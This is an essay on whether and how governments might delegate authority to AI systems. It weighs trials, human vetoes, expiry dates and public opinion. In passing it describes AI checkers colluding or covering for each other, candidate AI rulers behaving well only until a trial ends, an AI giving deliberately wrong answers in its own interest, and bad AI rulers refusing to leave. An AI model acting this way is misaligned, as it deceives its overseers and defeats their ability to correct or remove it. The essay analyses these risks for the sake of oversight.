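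The checkers might also miss the same mistakes as the ruler. Panels of today's models contain far fewer independent judges than their size suggests, so a bad law that gets past one may get past them all. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, adds that in a network of AIs that rely on one another, a malfunction in one could spread to the rest. In a purely conceptual argument, Inoue still prefers such a network to a single ruler or a few competing AIs, because its members would have reason to keep it stable.

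AIs could also collude by covering for each other instead of reporting what they found. They might not even need to communicate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices high by punishing competitors that undercut them.

A simple model shows what would make collusion less attractive. Suppose two AIs each gain 1 a year by letting the other's self-serving laws pass, and the arrangement survives from one year to the next with probability δ. To each AI, the arrangement is worth:

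1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

An AI that exposes its partner gets a single reward instead. If δ is 0.95, the reward has to exceed 20 to make exposure worthwhile. If people replace the checkers so often that δ falls to 0.5, a reward of just over 2 is enough. Frequent replacement and generous rewards should therefore help, as they do against corrupt inspectors. Neither would work on AIs that share a goal and care nothing for rewards, such as copies of one badly trained model. Somebody also has to tell whether an exposure is genuine, so people still need claims they can check.

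### What goes wrong when many rule

Governments that people can remove may still be very slow to correct mistakes. Scientists warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, but the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Scientists paid by the industry did much of the research in between, and they disputed the harm. People had noticed and reported the danger but could not agree about it. An AI ruler with no industry to please might have acted decades earlier. Kuypers proposes extending Popper's test because even peaceful ways of making decisions can be slow, wasteful or badly informed.

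Shared power can also lead to deadlock. In eighteenth-century Poland-Lithuania, a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything passed in it. Parliament could hardly reform the army or the taxes that paid for it, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country among themselves. Deadlock does less harm when existing arrangements work. After the election of June 2010, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a government, but the trains and schools kept running under a caretaker government.

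Polarisation weakens the threat of dismissal that Popper relied on. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates and found that only a small fraction put democratic principles ahead of party or policy. A ruler who breaks the rules may therefore stay in office because supporters dislike the alternative more. Narita finds that polarisation, populism and hate speech have grown more in democracies than elsewhere this century. He also estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy caused about 22 extra deaths per 100,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, largely because early restrictions were weaker and narrower.

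Rivalry between states is the hardest of these problems for defenders of distributed rule. Each state may prefer that everyone develop a dangerous technology slowly, yet hurry because it expects the others to hurry. Voters can replace their own government but not the foreign governments it fears. Inoue thinks competing owners of superintelligence would probably end up in such a race and neglect everyone else's interests.

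States have sometimes escaped this trap without a common ruler. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. But substitutes were available, and giving up the chemicals did not leave a country open to attack. An AI night watchman could stop an arms race by force, but the states it restrained would be unable to correct its mistakes.

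## How much government to delegate, and on what terms

A country deciding whether to let an AI govern cannot know in advance what kind of ruler it will get. Suppose the present human government counts as 0, a good AI ruler as +10 and a bad one as −100. If the handover is permanent and the AI has a chance *p* of being good, the expected value of the handover is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is above 100/110, so people would need to be about 91 percent confident that the AI would be good.

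If people could remove a bad ruler in time to prevent the harm in nine cases out of ten, the average harm from a bad ruler would be only 10, and 50 percent confidence would be enough.

The right comparison may also be human governments dealing with superintelligence, rather than the present government. Someone who expects them to handle it badly, perhaps by racing one another into a war, might score continued human rule at −20. That person would then need only about 73 percent confidence to justify a permanent handover.

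All these figures come from one formula. Let *G* be the value of a good AI ruler, *B* the value of a bad one, *H* the value of continued human rule, and *q* the chance that people remove a bad ruler in time and return to human rule. A handover is worthwhile if:

pG + (1 − p)(qH + (1 − q)B) > H

which rearranges to:

p/(1 − p) > (1 − q)(H − B)/(G − H)

| Value of continued human rule | Confidence needed if the AI is permanent | Confidence needed if people remove nine bad rulers in ten |
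|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% |
| −20 | 73% | 21% |
| −100 | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

The numbers are invented, but they help show where people disagree. The bottom row matches the position of the laboratory worker who told Teslo that rule by AI was better than everybody dying. Alexander would hand over power once people were satisfied that the AI was aligned, which assumes that *p* can get close to 1. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that. Popper's test is about *q*.

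*G* should include only what an AI ruler would add to the benefits of AI under human government. Supporters might object that +10 is far too low for a ruler that could end most disease, but an AI can design drugs without governing anybody. If *G* were +100, a permanent handover would need only 50 percent confidence.

A trial could raise people's confidence that an AI would govern well. Suppose 80 out of 100 candidate AIs would do so. To raise the share of good candidates from 80 to 91 percent, the trial has to reject more than 12 of the 20 bad ones without rejecting any good ones. If it rejects 18 bad candidates, 98 percent of those that pass are good. If most of the bad candidates recognise the trial and behave well until it ends, so that it rejects only five, 84 percent of those that pass are good.

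### Objections to a faultless ruler

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a good AI ruler would not be a gain. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow argues that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

He relies on Pettit's account of domination, in which a power dominates people if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of their interests and opinions. Democratic laws also interfere with people, but they need not dominate anyone as long as citizens can effectively contest them.

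Sparrow considers a design in which the AI acts as an executive, asking people what they want and finding the best way to achieve it. He sees some merit in this, but thinks a government must also lose power if it fails to convince its citizens. Citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, which a superintelligence could presumably prevent.

Sparrow also thinks a guarantee that the AI will never want to harm people is not enough. If it could harm them should it ever want to, they still depend on its will. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and making its motives permanent would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what is good for people. The difference between an AI that never will want to harm people and one that never could want to is subtle,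 and Sparrow admits that the case pushes his intuitions about liberty to their limits.

His argument is easier to accept when he describes daily life. People who depend on a powerful superior try to anticipate its wishes and avoid displeasing it, even if it has always treated them well. A town that wanted a new school might word its request to please the AI and not mention last year's flood.

In the worked example, suppose living under domination lowers the value of a permanent handover by 5, whether the AI is good or bad. The confidence in the AI's goodness needed to justify the handover then rises from 91 to about 95 percent. If domination lowers the value by 10 or more, even certainty that the AI is good would not justify the handover.

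One criticism is that Pettit's standard may be impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower any individual, so everyone already depends on other people's goodwill. But millions of people would have to organise to do this, and many might refuse, whereas a superintelligence could do it alone.

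A bigger difficulty with using Sparrow's argument against handover is that it applies to more than rulers. A superintelligent adviser would also dominate people if it could seize power whenever it wanted. Sparrow accepts this and concludes that people have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. He offers less guidance to a country that cannot stop that research elsewhere, though his reasoning would favour whichever arrangement leaves people most able to resist.

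### Can people defer conditionally?

A separate objection is that nobody can defer to a superintelligence conditionally. Suppose people agree to follow an AI's judgement unless it is wrong. If they regard it as superintelligent, they believe it judges better than they do, including about whether it is wrong. Whenever they disagreed with it, they would conclude that they were probably the ones mistaken. They would never use their right to reject its judgement, so their deference would be unconditional in practice.

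Suppose an official is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 99 percent, and their errors are independent. The chance that the AI is right and the official wrong is 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.198. The chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The AI is right in 96 percent of their disagreements, so an official who overrules it will nearly always make things worse.

The result changes if the official doubts the AI's aims as well as its competence. If there is a 10 percent chance that the AI has its own interest in the question and deliberately gives the wrong answer, it is right in only 67 percent of disagreements. The official should then overrule it whenever accepting a bad decision would do more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good one.

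People can also defer to an AI conditionally, if they can apply the condition without judging the AI's reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority's instructions should replace people's own reasoning where following them works out better. But in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he noted that some mistakes are obvious without redoing the work. For example, if exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction, a whole-number answer must be wrong. A law could similarly end an AI's mandate on a fixed date, or if flood deaths passed a certain figure. This works only if people do not then ask the AI whether to make an exception.

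A milder form of the same problem leads Revel and Pénigaud to warn against treating AI summaries of public opinion as binding. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who should run the country. They would rather people used the summaries as a compass, which shows directions without prescribing a route.

### The comparison with courts and central banks

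Supporters of delegation can reply that citizens already defer to institutions they do not understand. Few people can follow a central bank's models or a ruling on patent law, and no citizen can reverse a decision just by disagreeing with it.

People can obey a court while believing it is wrong. Justice Robert Jackson of the United States Supreme Court wrote in 1953 that the Court's rulings were final, but not because the Court was infallible. People obey because disputes have to end somewhere, and the losers can keep arguing that the judges were wrong and sometimes get the result reversed. The Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895, and a constitutional amendment permitted it in 1913. Central banks are easier to redirect than courts. New Zealand added employment to its central bank's objectives in 2018 and removed it in 2023.

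Courts also depend on other people to carry out their orders, and outside lawyers can understand and criticise their reasoning. The comparison therefore supports giving an AI the final say over a defined set of disputes, under a law that people can change and human officials enforce, but not making it a permanent ruler with unlimited scope. Eighteen years is also a long time to wait for a correction, so even the deference people accept today has a drawback.

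### What leading figures said in late 2026

By November 2026, the heads of several large AI companies had publicly rejected handover, and much of the argument was about whether their plans were consistent with that position.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave his personal views in a Harvard lecture that he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies because people think this is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Ball said he despises this consensus and rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy".

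Ball's main evidence is that people who hold the view have overestimated the speed of change. If they had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point against confident timetables, but a healthy job market is little evidence about whether governments will delegate their decisions. Ball also conceded that if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go "out the window". In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), he says his team's overarching question is how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency, which implies that he does not expect existing institutions to be enough.

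Amodei rejected governance by AI in reply to the Axios report about opinion inside Anthropic. In a post quoted in Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, he called governance by AI a "terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applies equally to it. He distinguished it from automating tasks such as driving or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks greater autonomy is often desirable and would save many lives.

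This is a stronger position than a demand for 91 percent confidence, because it rules out any trade of self-government for better results. But his principle does not by itself exclude every AI ruler. If voters freely chose an AI president for a fixed term and could remove it, they would not obviously have sacrificed either legitimacy or self-determination.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mills's original report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), had listed several of them. In February he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits his distinction, since a self-driving car does not govern anyone. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less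 well, because it describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of government. But Amodei offered this as one possibility and said the AIs' judgement could derive from human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

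Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) raises a doubt that would remain even if Amodei were sincere. Lovely argues that AI companies are building machines to replace people, that nobody voted for this, and that nobody would if given the chance.

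Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Their public positions are close to his. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Teslo's objection is about consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or when most of humanity would agree to such a regime. According to Mowshowitz, she also told a reporter that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If she is right, their work on superintelligence is poor evidence that they approve of where it leads.

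Mowshowitz complains that opponents of handover, himself included, have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. He thinks the other alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak's plan, for example, depends on keeping any misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz points out that this requires a limit on how fast AI advances, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

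Mowshowitz doubts that continued human rule, valued at 0 in the worked choice, would stay that high once superintelligence exists. A lower value would reduce the confidence needed for a handover, but it would not make any particular AI more trustworthy. If he is right, the decision to build superintelligence also matters more than the later decision about who governs, because by then all the remaining options may be bad.

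### What the public thinks

Most Americans are wary of AI, but the available polls measure opinion on the pace of AI more than on its use in government. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 percent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. People could hold all of these views and still support delegating some government work to an AI, such as running the tax office.

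Blue Rose Research came closer to the question when it polled just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that people in Silicon Valley imagine. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Americans do not see these visions of utopia as desirable.

Public support for AI in government may depend heavily on how much power the AI would have, and on the country. In 2021, before ChatGPT, IE University in Spain asked people in several countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. About half of Europeans and three quarters of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 percent of Americans were against. The proposal would have left most seats to people, so it was much more modest than handing the whole government to an AI.

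A government that imposed an AI ruler on an unwilling majority could hardly claim to have the public's consent. Majority support would not settle the question of consent either, because a permanent handover would also bind people who are too young to vote or not yet born.

### Partial delegation

Governments can give an AI limited authority. They can restrict it to advice or to particular tasks, let people veto its decisions, or set a date on which its authority ends.

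| Arrangement | What happens if people do nothing | What people must be able to do | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | No decision | Judge the advice | They stop disagreeing with it |
| Bounded tasks | The AI decides within its limits | Notice when it exceeds them | The limits gradually widen |
| Human veto | The AI's decision stands | Spot bad decisions in time | There are too many to check |
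| Expiry date | The AI's authority ends | Manage without it | Renewal becomes routine |

Limiting the AI to advice is less safe than it sounds, because a minister who always follows the advice has in effect stopped deciding. One remedy is to make ministers write down their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People were less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI under these methods than when they were just shown an explanation. But they liked the most effective methods least, so busy ministers would probably try to avoid them.

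Delegating a bounded task to an AI works best where results appear quickly and people can reverse a mistake. Timing traffic lights is therefore a much better candidate than setting the pension age. Limits on an AI's powers may also be easier to enforce than limits on its policy area. An AI in charge of "transport" can claim a say in housing and energy because they affect transport. It is harder to dispute a fixed spending limit or a ban on commanding police, running elections or choosing who maintains the AI.

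A human veto depends on how many decisions people can examine. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 50 are bad, and inspectors check 100 at random. They have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one bad decision on the first day, and a 99 percent chance within ten days. Random checks would reveal a pattern of bad decisions quickly, but nearly all of those decisions would already have taken effect. If the inspectors recognise only one in ten of the bad decisions they check, their chance of finding any within ten days falls to about 40 percent.

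It also matters whether the AI's decision stands when people cannot agree. Since 2011, some European Union fines on governments that break its budget rules have taken effect unless a large majority of member governments votes against them. Governments adopted this rule to make the fines harder to block. A similar veto over an AI would favour the AI whenever people were divided, whereas requiring their approval would favour the status quo.

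An expiry date helps mainly by letting people renew good rulers and dismiss bad ones. Suppose the gains and losses in the worked choice build up evenly over 50 years. A single one-year term limits a bad ruler's harm to 2, but it also limits a good ruler's benefit to 0.2, so people would still need to be 91 percent confident that the ruler is good. If they could renew every good ruler and dismiss every bad one after a year, a good ruler would still bring 10 over the whole period and a bad one would do only 2 in harm, so they would need just 17 percent confidence. If one bad ruler in 20 refused to leave, they would need 41 percent.

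Legislatures often renew temporary powers. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two kept expiry dates and lapsed in 2020, when Congress could not agree on renewing them. An AI's authority could also lapse, but only if the country could still run its hospitals and pay its pensions without the AI. Regular practice without the AI would show whether it could.

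Competition could also weaken any of these limits. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee known as roon writes that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. A ministry that waits for human approval may lose out to another country's ministry that does not. This pressure is strongest in areas like defence and weakest in areas like school timetables, where a country loses little by being slower than its neighbours.

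### Diella's terms

Albania's virtual minister, Diella, has far less authority than its title suggests. In the planned design, it gives advice that a person has to approve.

Those terms protect against a bad recommendation but do little about the people who control the system. A reviewer who checks how Diella scored the bids may not notice that somebody wrote the tender so that only one firm could qualify. Investigators are looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella, and reviewing Diella's scores would not be enough to rule out a scheme like that.

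Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has also proposed a wider advisory role. In October 2025 he said Diella would have 83 "children", an AI assistant for each of his party's 83 members of parliament. They would follow debates and brief any member who had missed one. Members of parliament are supposed to hold the government to account, which would be harder if the government ran the system that advised them. An advice-only arrangement would be safer if parliament chose and maintained its own assistants.

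Albania could test Rama's promise of corruption-free tenders by randomly assigning similar contracts to either Diella's process or the existing one. Auditors from outside the agency could then compare the prices, the number of bidders and how often the same firms won.
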